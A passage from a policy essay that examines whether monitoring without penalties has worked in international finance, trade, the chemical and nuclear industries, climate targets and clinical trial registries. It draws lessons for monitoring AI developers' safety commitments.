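If a monitor then makes the careless signatories test 50 per cent of their models, the average for all signatories rises to 82 per cent and the gap to 48 points. Monitoring caused 6 of those points, but a naive comparison would attribute all 48 to the pledge. The monitor substantially increased testing among the careless signatories, but its effect on the average is small because so few careless developers signed.

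Real data don't identify which developers are careful, so a researcher can adjust for a company's size or income but not easily for how much its leaders care about safety. Comparing each developer's behavior before and after it signed helps, unless it became careful shortly before signing.

### The dispute over Article VIII

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found signs that the countries that accepted Article VIII were already inclined to comply with it. The share of them that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting about four years before acceptance. Even long before acceptance, they had restricted payments less than countries that never accepted. The IMF also tended to encourage acceptance only once a country had removed most of its restrictions.

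To account for unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein jointly estimated which countries accept Article VIII, which of those restrict payments, and which non-accepting countries restrict them. If hidden causes make a country both more likely to accept and less likely to restrict, the unexplained parts of those two decisions will be negatively correlated. For countries that had accepted, the correlation was −0.53. Von Stein concluded that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that standard methods attribute to the obligation. The remaining effect was a reduction of 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and close to nothing from the second year on. On this view, Article VIII mainly screens countries. Investors can use acceptance to identify governments that are likely to stay open, but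 accepting does little to prevent a government from restricting payments later.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Governments that intend to comply are the most likely to join, and once they join, they have a reputation to protect when compliance becomes inconvenient. The treaty might even cause early reform, if governments change their policies before joining to avoid embarrassment later. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and doubted it, because restrictions became more common again after the year of acceptance, which would be surprising if governments were protecting their reputations.

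Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objection was more damaging. Von Stein had changed several parts of the model at once, including how it handled the time since a country's last restrictions. They made only that change to Simmons's original model, which reduced the estimated effect one year after restrictions to 12.4 points. Their replication of von Stein's full model gave 12.9. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how the models handled time, not from selection. They also argued that one variable in von Stein's model predicted acceptance almost perfectly, which made the estimates unreliable.

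For each country that accepted, they then looked for one that had not accepted but had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated chance of accepting. They also added rough measures of a government's commitment to openness, such as membership of the world trade system. They found matches for 42 to 47 of 66 countries, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after acceptance, the countries that had accepted were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

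Matching assumes that no important difference between the paired countries went unmeasured, which is the point in dispute. Lupu (2013) later argued in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* that existing methods for this problem had significant limitations, and proposed another. Still, even von Stein finds some effect in the first year, when a government is most likely to relapse. It seems that acceptance helped somewhat at that stage, and that the raw gap of 50 points greatly exaggerates its effect.

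None of these estimates isolates the effect of monitoring, because the studies compare countries that accepted the obligations of Article VIII with countries that didn't. Until 1977, countries that had accepted could avoid the IMF's regular reviews, while the others had to undergo them. For the first ten years of the data, the countries under closer inspection were therefore the ones that hadn't made the commitment.

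### What AI commitments may lack

In all three regimes, the monitor had a common standard and a routine way to check compliance with it. The regimes differed most in who reacted when the monitor found poor compliance.

| | Standard | Inspection | Who reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Forty recommendations, plus a test of practice | Visits by foreign experts, then repeated reviews of listed countries | Banks and investors, often as part of their routine checks |
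| Basel Committee | Detailed capital rules in 14 parts | Review by other members | Other supervisors, analysts and rating agencies |
| IMF Article VIII | No restrictions on ordinary foreign payments | Published data, and regular reviews of all members since the late 1970s | Traders and investors, in Simmons's account |
| Seoul AI commitments | Each company sets its own thresholds | None built in; outsiders mostly read what companies publish | Customers, staff and lawmakers, if they notice |

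A body monitoring AI safety commitments could copy some of this fairly easily. Signatories could agree on common definitions, set a fixed date for each review, and accept the Basel rule that the party under review has to show that a deviation is harmless. Each company would still decide whether to let inspectors in.

The audience for the findings is harder to copy. Bank staff check the grey list as part of their job, whereas a company buying an AI model has no comparable routine and may never hear that the developer skipped a test. Without such an audience, a deviation can continue even after it is exposed. The Basel team detected and measured the EU's exemption, but the EU kept it. In the earlier inequality, detection was almost certain but the expected loss was small. The nearest equivalent to the grey list for AI would be a large buyer, an insurer or a cloud provider whose own rules required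 it to check a developer's record before doing business with that developer.

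## Did monitoring without fines work in international trade?

Banks read the grey list because dealing with a listed country can get them into trouble. Reports on trade policy have no readers with a similar incentive. When a government raises a tariff on steel, its own steelmakers are pleased, its car buyers pay slightly more without knowing why, and the biggest losers are foreign steelworkers, who can't vote that government out. Foreign governments can complain or retaliate, but most protect some industry of their own.

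### The G20's promise of 2008

The leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, met in Washington in November 2008, as banks were failing and trade was collapsing. They wanted to avoid a repeat of the early 1930s, when governments responded to a slump by raising tariffs against one another. The OECD's *Washington DC, United States 2008* records their pledge that for the next twelve months they would "refrain from raising new barriers to investment or to trade in goods and services", impose no new export restrictions, and not stimulate exports in ways that broke the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). They later extended this standstill several times, finally to the end of 2018, without ever attaching a penalty for breaking it.

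The ban on new barriers went further than trade law. WTO members accept ceilings on their tariffs, but many charge far less than the ceiling, so such a government could double a tariff legally but still break its G20 promise. The clause on stimulating exports covered only measures that WTO rules already prohibited, so a government that helped its exporters in a permitted way, for example by refunding their sales tax, did not break the promise.

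The G20 asked three international bodies to monitor the promise. The WTO covers trade, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, cover investment. In 2009 they began publishing reports every six months, according to the OECD's *27th report on G20 trade and investment measures*. The reports list what governments have done, but not whether it broke the promise. WTO monitoring normally leaves that judgement to the organisation's members, as Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini (2020) explain in *The role of WTO Committees through the lens of Specific Trade Concerns*.

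In 2009, Global Trade Alert, an independent group of researchers, started its own count of government actions that favour domestic firms over foreign ones, including subsidies and bailouts. GlobalCapital's *Warning issued over protectionism surge* reported the group's finding that protectionism jumped in the third quarter of 2011, a year after the G20 had called its pledge "unwavering".

### Why the counts differ

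Between October 2023 and October 2024, the WTO counted 91 new restrictions on trade in goods by G20 economies and 141 measures that made trade easier. By then, G20 import restrictions introduced since the financial crisis and still in force covered 13.1 per cent of the group's imports, according to a joint summary by UNCTAD and the other two bodies. That figure excludes anti-dumping duties and similar remedies against foreign goods sold too cheaply.

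*Mend it, don't end it*, a brief that think tanks prepared for the G20, used a much broader definition and found that by March 2018 more than 80 per cent of the G20's goods exports were competing against trade distortions introduced since November 2008.

Much of the gap comes from help for exporters. The brief's figure falls to 30 per cent when export-related distortions are excluded. Suppose a shoemaker sells $1 million of shoes in a country that has raised no barriers, but a competitor there comes from a country that has begun to subsidise its exports. A tally of exports facing distorted competition includes the whole $1 million, while a tally of import barriers includes none of it. The difference between the official figure and the brief's does not measure hidden protectionism, because the two also come from different years and one is a share of imports and the other a share of exports.

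The official monitors also report to the governments they monitor. The brief accuses the G20 of making them ineffective and concludes that its members "routinely violate" the pledge. That verdict is partly open to challenge, because the 2008 wording allowed any help for exporters that WTO rules permitted, and the brief itself asked leaders to widen the pledge.

### Did the promise hold protectionism back?

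Governments did not repeat the protectionism of the 1930s after the 2008 financial crisis. The WTO's *Report on G20 Trade Measures* (2021) credited G20 economies and other members with having prevented "a destructive acceleration" of protectionism during the pandemic. Monitoring may have helped by reassuring governments. A government that expects its neighbours to raise tariffs in a slump has a reason to raise its own first, and that reason is weaker when a report shows that few have done so.

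However, comparing 2008 with the 1930s doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. By 2008 the WTO had tariff ceilings and a system for settling disputes. Many manufacturers depended on imported parts and so opposed tariffs. Most governments could also cut interest rates or let their currencies fall, which was much harder under the gold standard. The ceilings can't be the whole explanation, since many governments could lawfully have raised tariffs much further than they did. But the pledge and the monitoring began within months of each other, so we can't know how governments would have behaved with the pledge alone.

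A less flattering explanation is that governments switched to forms of protection that the official monitors counted less fully or not at all. Evenett and Fritz (2019) titled one chapter of *Jaw Jaw not War War*, a Global Trade Alert report, "Covert jumbo protectionism is the norm". A government can help a carmaker with a cheap loan instead of a tariff, and the count of import barriers will not rise. If monitoring caused the switch, it improved the official record more than it improved governments' conduct.

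But governments had other reasons to prefer subsidies. In 2008 and 2009 many banks and carmakers were close to bankruptcy, and tariffs would not have saved the banks. To test whether monitoring caused the switch, a researcher could find a type of measure that monitors began counting partway through the period and check whether governments then used it less.

AI developers could make a similar move without breaking a promise. A company that has promised to test models before releasing them to the public can keep a risky model for internal use and skip the tests. A monitor that counts only public releases would report full compliance.

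Protectionism has since become much more open. The WTO's estimate of the trade covered by new G20 restrictions rose from $246 billion in its 2023 report to $829 billion in the next and $2.9 trillion in its 2025 report. In the 2025 report, new import measures alone covered 14.3 per cent of G20 imports. Responses to events since early 2025, when the United States began raising tariffs on most of its trading partners, accounted for 12.9 of those points. The stock of restrictions reached a record in the first half of 2026, according to the WTO's *Trade-facilitating measures help offset rise in new G20 trade restrictions* (2026).

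The 2025 tariffs did not break the standstill, because it had lapsed. But it still applied in March 2018, when the United States imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States announced those tariffs publicly, so better monitoring could not have helped. The American government evidently thought the tariffs were worth the retaliation they would bring.

### Reviews that nobody may use as evidence

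The WTO also examines each member's trade policy as a whole. The four largest traders undergo a Trade Policy Review every three years, the next sixteen every five years and most others every seven. WTO staff question the country's officials and write a report, and the government writes its own. Other members send written questions, then discuss both reports with the government in Geneva. The WTO publishes the results but gives no grade and sets no action plan.

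Under the mechanism's founding text, reviews are meant to improve compliance by making policies more transparent, but they cannot be used as a basis for enforcing obligations, bringing disputes or imposing new commitments. This restriction encourages frankness, because officials who expect their answers to be used in a legal dispute will say as little as possible. An AI developer deciding what to show an evaluator inside the company has the same worry, especially now that California is suing OpenAI.

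However, a review gives its readers no verdict to act on, and its effect is hard to measure. Every member undergoes reviews on a fixed timetable, so there is no unreviewed group for comparison. Comparing a country's policies just before and just after its review would miss any improvements the government had made earlier to look good.

### A registry with many blanks

WTO members must regularly report their subsidies to a shared record, but nobody fines them if they don't. The 2025 reports were due on 30 June 2025. Sixteen months later, 73 members had filed and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The submission rate has fallen from 77 per cent for the 1995 reports to 44 per cent for the 2025 reports.

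Some of this decline may have little to do with willingness to comply. The WTO has admitted dozens of members since 1995, many of them poor. Some governments also file very late, which may make recent rounds look worse than older ones. At the October 2026 meeting where the committee's chair gave these figures, members were still examining overdue reports from India and Peru.

Several members at the meeting acknowledged shortages of staff and expertise, as well as poor coordination within governments. Chayes and Chayes gave a similar explanation for missing reports under the ozone treaty and recommended help over punishment. But when the WTO invited 33 members to a round of technical assistance in November 2026, only nine said they would take part.

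The United States has pointed out that many missing WTO submissions are "nil notifications", in which a government states that it has nothing to report (World Trade Scanner, *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms*). These require much less expertise than a full report, so lack of capacity is a weaker excuse for omitting them.

Governments with large subsidies have a further reason not to report, because a detailed notification could help a trading partner build a case against them. This may partly explain why subsidy reporting is so poor. World Trade Scanner put compliance across all WTO notification duties at 78.7 per cent at the end of 2025.

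A blank in the registry could mean that a country has no subsidies, lacks the staff to report them or is hiding them. A government that files a nil notification at least goes on record as having no subsidies, and others can check that claim. An AI incident registry could likewise require developers to declare when they have had no incidents, so that a missing report would not be taken to mean there were none.

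### Questions in committee

Trading partners sometimes notice rules that a government has not reported. Two WTO committees deal with rules that can keep out imports even if their stated aim is to protect people or the environment. One covers food safety and animal and plant health, and the other covers technical barriers such as labelling requirements. Any member can question another's rule by raising a "specific trade concern". Cassehgari Posada and colleagues found that 32 per cent of the concerns raised in the committee on technical barriers were about measures that the responsible government had never reported.

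In *Reforming WTO Conflict Management*, Wolfe (2020) follows one concern from the start. In December 2018, the European Union notified the committee that it would not renew its approval of chlorothalonil, a fungicide. In February, six members sent comments directly to the EU. At the committee's March meeting, three members asked questions in writing and seven asked questions aloud. The EU later replied in writing, but the issue came up at two further meetings, and nothing showed whether the answers satisfied anyone.

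Much of this pressure is private. Between 2005 and 2014, the EU sent other members 818 comments on their rules but raised only 161 concerns in the two committees, according to figures Wolfe cites.

Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström (*In the Shadow of the DSU*, 2013) found that the "overwhelming majority" of concerns raised in both committees never became formal disputes. They thought the committees' work significantly helped to defuse conflicts. The table shows what happened to concerns about technical barriers, using the later count by Cassehgari Posada and colleagues.

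| Concerns raised, March 1995 to March 2018 | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 555 |
| Led to a formal dispute | 20 |
| No dispute, and nobody raised it again for at least 24 months | 475 |
| No dispute, but still ongoing | 60 |

Cassehgari Posada and colleagues describe the 475 as "presumably" resolved, acknowledging that a member may have dropped a concern because it gave up or took the matter elsewhere. The record looks less impressive in the food safety committee, where members can report outcomes. In 2020 they reported 35 concerns as resolved and 42 as partly resolved, while more than 230 raised since 1995 remained unresolved, according to Food Safety News' *WTO report shows food safety dominates new trade concerns* (2021). These figures may undercount resolved concerns, because members are reluctant to report their settlements, especially those that favour one trading partner over others,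 as Wolfe notes.

The committees probably settle the easier conflicts. Of the 22 technical-barrier disputes that had begun as concerns, 15 reached an adopted ruling, compared with 9 of the 32 that had not begun that way. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues cite research by Kateryna Holzer, who found that talks failed where public opinion strongly supported a rule, as with Europe's restrictions on asbestos, or where relations between the two countries were deteriorating.

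Raising a concern early may help prevent a dispute. Only 2 per cent of concerns about draft rules led to a dispute, compared with 5 per cent of those about rules already adopted. The numbers are small (7 and 13 cases), and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Still, a government can change a draft more easily than an adopted rule. AI developers could likewise publish proposed changes to their safety frameworks before adopting them, so that critics could object to any weakening.

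The committees have an advantage over the G20 reports because their questions often come from governments acting on behalf of their own firms, which know the rule in detail and want it changed. But when an AI developer skips a safety test, the people at risk may be members of the public who have never heard of it.

### Do the committees need a court behind them?

A government that gives a poor answer in committee may later face a formal dispute. The WTO's dispute system can't fine anyone, but if a government loses a dispute and keeps its rule, the government that complained may get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Wolfe suggests the hint of a dispute helps officials persuade colleagues at home to change a rule. He also thinks the prospect of embarrassing questions might be just as effective. The small number of disputes is consistent with either explanation.

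The breakdown of the WTO's appeals system offers a partial test of whether the committees depended on the threat of litigation. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* recounts that the Appellate Body has not heard an appeal since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Lower panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can stall the case by appealing to a body with no members, which keeps the winner from getting permission to retaliate. Some members have agreed to use a substitute appeals system among themselves. If the committees had depended entirely on the threat of litigation, we would expect governments to lose interest in raising concerns there.

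Monitoring without fines did not work in international trade. The WTO reported in 2024 that the number of concerns raised in its committees was still increasing, in some cases sharply. Governments also filed 10 disputes in 2024 and 13 in 2025 (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026). The 2025 total was the highest in six years (*2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*, 2026).

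Governments evidently still find the committees useful, but the committees may not resolve as many conflicts as before. Governments may be raising more concerns because there are more trade barriers, or because they now bring to a committee issues they would once have brought to a panel. The threat of a dispute has also weakened, though it still exists.

A better test would measure how often members changed a rule after another member questioned it, and compare those that joined the substitute appeals system with those that did not, before and after 2019. If those outside the system became less responsive, the committees' influence probably depended on the threat of litigation. If both groups responded as before, questioning alone may be enough. That would be encouraging for AI, because developers could agree to answer one another's questions about safety far more easily than governments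 could create a court with authority over all of them.

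## What happened when whole industries monitored their own pledges?

WTO committees let governments question one another's rules. Companies have tried similar arrangements through trade associations, which write a code for their members and check, with varying rigour, whether they follow it. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is the closest test of such a code without sanctions. American law requires chemical plants to report toxic emissions whether or not their owners belong, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

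### A promise after Bhopal

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation, because most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

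The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. It specified practices without setting performance standards. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets, as AI developers do under the Seoul commitments.

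Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel members who ignored the codes, but it never did, and competition law limited the other penalties it could use. Its approach, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", relied on meetings where slow companies might feel embarrassed in front of faster ones, and it later began offering the slower ones help.

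### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. There were only 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, based on the size of spill that requires an emergency response. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

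Large companies, companies that mainly made chemicals and companies with well-known names had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and they were more likely to belong. Members also tended to pollute more than similar companies, so simply comparing their emissions with everyone else's would make the programme look worse than it was. The earlier example of 100 AI developers had the opposite bias, because the careful developers were keener to sign and so made a useless pledge look effective.

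King and Lenox therefore also compared how fast companies improved, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between companies, but this test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but the pace increased after 1990 only among companies outside Responsible Care. Members kept improving at about the same rate as before the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing the attention of campaigners and others to non-members.

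These results don't show that members broke the codes. A company could follow them and still reduce its pollution more slowly than its rivals, because the codes didn't set a rate of reduction. In Raustiala's terms, the programme could have had high compliance and low effectiveness.

### Separating the programme from its members

Members may have improved slowly because their pollution was harder to reduce, not because of the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more willing to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing had changed there. If plants that enter for such reasons then pollute less than similar plants outside,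 the programme probably caused the difference.

The method works only if cleaning up the New Jersey plant does not make it cheaper to clean up the one in Louisiana, and only for companies with more than one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors of membership, such as whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. These are less convincing because companies that joined early may differ from others in ways that affect pollution.

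Their final estimates, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of normal progress and doesn't mean that members' pollution was rising over time.

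The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. In a simple regression, members' plants polluted about 20 per cent more per employee than similar plants, but the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent after the researchers corrected for who joined. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

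Joining might even make a company less careful. King and Lenox argue that membership works like insurance, because a company accused of negligence can reply that it follows the industry's accepted code. In the inequality for Alder, membership would then lower *a*, the chance that an audience acts on a bad report. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it directly.

### When outsiders began to check

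In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry answered the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced third-party verification for security. It soon extended outside checks to the whole programme. From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditors to examine their headquarters and plants, and they had to renew their certificates every three years.

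*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

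Regardless of how independent the auditors were, what they examined may explain these results. They checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the programme still set no limits on a plant's emissions. A voluntary programme also had less to add as regulation expanded. In a 2013 draft of their study, Vidovic and colleagues note that by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

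The studies could have missed some benefit, because members knew from 2002 that audits were coming, and any improvements they made in preparation would be counted in the period before certification. Still, an AI auditor who confirmed only that a developer had a safety framework and a process for reviewing it would repeat the chemical industry's design.

### Inspections among nuclear operators

The strongest case for industry monitoring comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by December, as a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes what followed as a transformation of nuclear safety. His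 title echoes a power company executive who told his peers that each was a hostage of all the others. One more accident might have led the public and the government to close every nuclear plant, since electricity can come from other sources.

The institute's inspectors visit each plant and assess its staff, equipment, procedures and management. By 2010 they had carried out more than 1,200 reviews, or over 16 per plant. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, describe how the institute used the results:

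1. Inspectors briefed the company's chief executive in person, with the plant's managers present.
2. At an annual meeting, the institute's president showed all the chief executives how each company had scored, from one (best) to five.
3. The best performers received praise and a plaque, and the worst had to sit through a frank discussion of their problems.

One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment". The institute at first sent its reports to the whole industry, but Rees noticed that inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives feared the consequences of blunt reports. The institute then began giving each full report only to the plant's owner, and its head later said this had made discussions more candid. Peer embarrassment therefore did not depend on the public, or even the rest of the industry, reading the details.

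Embarrassment was not enough to fix the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Inspectors found that managers were failing to enforce standards, and a year later the plant still had serious problems. The institute's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the plant, and met him privately, but the next inspection again found many faults. The institute then set up an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the needed changes. The managers paid no fine, but losing their jobs was a heavy penalty.

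Nuclear safety did improve. Unplanned shutdowns became less likely after 1979, especially at plants that had been most prone to them, and the country had no further major accident in the period Taylor and Wolak reviewed. But the institute inspected every plant, which left no uninspected group for comparison. The government regulator also changed its oversight after the accident. Later, mergers gave experienced operators control of more plants, and some states began rewarding companies whose plants ran more reliably. The accident itself may have frightened operators into taking more care.

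### The regulator and the insurers behind the institute

Unlike the institute, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed its assessment to the commission, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that ignored its peers risked losing the income from an entire plant.

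Critics doubted that the commission was so strict. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a commission official who complained in 1987 that the commission had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. Taylor and Wolak also mention claims that the commission left much of its oversight to the institute. But even a passive regulator could close a plant, and operators knew that another accident might force it to act.

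Insurers added to the pressure. Devanney, a blogger who advocates nuclear power, writes that membership in the institute is voluntary in theory, but that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He adds that the federal Price-Anderson Act in effect made operators insure one another. If he is right, an operator could not easily escape inspection by leaving, and operators had a direct financial interest in one another's safety. By contrast, members could leave the chemical association without losing the right or the means to operate.

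### Climate targets that disappeared

Many companies have made climate promises with no comparable body to check them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies had reported their targets and progress to CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures.

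| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 9% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company had not met it and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due. Finnair, for example, announced in 2017 that it would cut the carbon intensity of its operations by about 17 per cent from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. The airline had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

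Some companies replaced their old targets with more ambitious ones, so not every disappearance was an attempt to hide failure. But Jiang and colleagues could work out the results for companies that had promised a fixed reduction in total emissions, and 63 per cent of those whose targets disappeared would have missed them. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 per cent happened in 2020. The true number of disappearances may be higher, because the study left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

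When companies missed their targets, their share prices did not change significantly in the three days around the release of the results. These companies also did not get significantly worse press coverage or environmental ratings, or more shareholder proposals, than companies that met their targets. Announcing a target, however, had improved a company's press coverage and ratings. Companies therefore gained from making a promise and lost little by breaking it, as Alder did when it promised thirty days of testing that nobody monitored.

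The press reported only three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had already admitted them in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz shares did about 6 per cent worse than expected and FedEx shares about 4 per cent worse. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't show that the articles caused these reactions. If they did, investors were willing to act once they heard about a failure, but the companies they punished were ones that had been honest about failing.

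Pressure may also have encouraged companies to drop targets. Targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there may have found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, they suggest, companies elsewhere may have reported their success less accurately.

### When one company's failure hurts the rest

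Members of an industry have the strongest reason to monitor one another when one member's failure hurts them all. Nuclear operators therefore had the strongest reason, followed by chemical companies. Companies with climate targets had little reason, because a missed target at FedEx, for example, did no obvious harm to Kraft Heinz.

| | What one company's failure could cost the others | Who checked | What a laggard faced |
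|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Their whole nuclear business | Expert inspectors from a joint institute | Embarrassment, removal of managers, possible closure |
| Responsible Care | Public trust, and stricter laws | Each company, then outside auditors | Mild pressure from other members |
| 2020 climate targets | Very little | Usually nobody | Usually nothing |

A shared reputation gives a company more reason to care about its rivals' conduct than about its own. Suppose that carelessness at one of 100 chemical companies costs every company $1 million in lost goodwill, and that the careless company could prevent this by spending $5 million. It won't, because it bears only $1 million of the $100 million loss. The other 99 companies would want to make it spend the money, but they would have to find out which company is careless and have some power over it. Nuclear operators had inspectors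 and a regulator to do this, while the chemical association had self-assessments and, later, audits that did not limit emissions.

An industry can also protect its reputation without improving its conduct. King and Lenox note that overfishing hurts the fishermen themselves, while pollution hurts chemical companies mainly by damaging their reputations, which a trade association can try to improve through public relations. The national commission that investigated the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill found a similar conflict of interest in the American Petroleum Institute, which was the oil industry's main lobbyist and also wrote its safety standards. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The nuclear institute avoided this conflict by working only on safety. The commission's co-chairman said that any similar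 body for oil would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fears, since a catastrophe at one laboratory could bring restrictions on all of them. But a smaller failure at one developer may send its customers to a rival, which then has less reason to help that developer improve. Nuclear operators in the institute's early years sold power at regulated prices, so they had little to gain from taking risks and could share what they learned. Taylor and Wolak worried that this was changing as more plants sold into open markets, where electricity that cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to produce could briefly sell for as much as $3,000. At such prices, an owner might put off a safety shutdown. Leading AI developers face a similar temptation whenever a delay could let a rival overtake them, so an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum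 would probably need more power over its members than the nuclear institute had.

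## Do registries, public disclosure and outside audits work equally well?

Registries, disclosure rules and audits have had fairer tests than the nuclear inspections did, because researchers in medicine, drinking water, workplace safety and factory pollution could often compare organisations that came under a rule with similar ones that did not. In most of these fields, however, a regulator could also punish the underlying conduct, so the studies mostly show how much information adds to a penalty rather than how much it achieves alone.

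### Registering medical trials

Suppose a company runs ten trials of a useless drug, gets good results in two by luck, and publishes only those two. Doctors will think the drug works. A registry can expose this if researchers enter every trial before they know its result, because anyone can then see that eight trials were never published.

Registration of clinical trials was patchy until medical journals began to require it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that their journals would not publish a trial unless its researchers had entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials starting from July 2005, and trials already under way had until that September to register. Registrations rose steeply as the deadline approached.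 There was no comparison group, but it is hard to see why else so many researchers would have registered in the same few months.

The editors controlled publication, which almost every researcher wants, though they could not fine anyone. They could check compliance in minutes because a registry shows when each entry was made. They made this check a routine part of handling a paper, much as traders consulted the law merchant before a deal. Several leading journals also adopted the rule together, so a researcher could not easily escape it by submitting to a rival journal.

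Editors have much less influence over later duties, such as posting results. For many trials, a 2007 American law requires the people in charge to post results in the government's registry, usually within a year of finishing. By then, researchers may already have published, or may have a disappointing result they never meant to send to a journal. The law allows fines for missing results, but the government had imposed none by 2014, when Maruani and colleagues tested a much milder measure.

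*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes an experiment in which a random selection of investigators who had completed trials of treatments already on the market received email reminders. Six months later, investigators had posted results for 24 per cent of the trials in the reminder group, compared with 14 per cent of the others. A German registry had a similar result in 2023 when it emailed researchers who had started but not finished registering a trial. After five weeks, 11 per cent of those trials had complete registrations, compared with 4 per cent of trials whose researchers received no email.

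A ten-point gain is a good result for an email. It fits the managerial view that people often miss deadlines because they are busy or disorganised, although recipients also learn from a reminder that somebody is checking. Even with a reminder, about three-quarters of the trials still had no posted results after six months.

Public trackers go further by naming those who are late. The EU Trials Tracker website shows which companies and universities have failed to report results on the European registry. It launched alongside an advocacy campaign, and *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* credits both with spurring policymakers to demand change from institutions, which then quickly became better at reporting. This evidence is weaker than that from the email experiments, because the tracker covered everyone at once and its effect can't be separated from the campaign's.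 It does suggest that the tracker mattered mainly because campaigners and policymakers used it.

### Telling customers about their water

Editors and campaigners read registries as part of their work. American drinking-water law tried informing the general public instead. Under amendments that Congress passed in 1996, each local water supplier has to produce a yearly report on contaminants in its water and any violations of the standards. The first reports covered 1998. The method of delivery depends on the supplier's size:

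- A supplier with up to 500 customers only has to provide the report on request.
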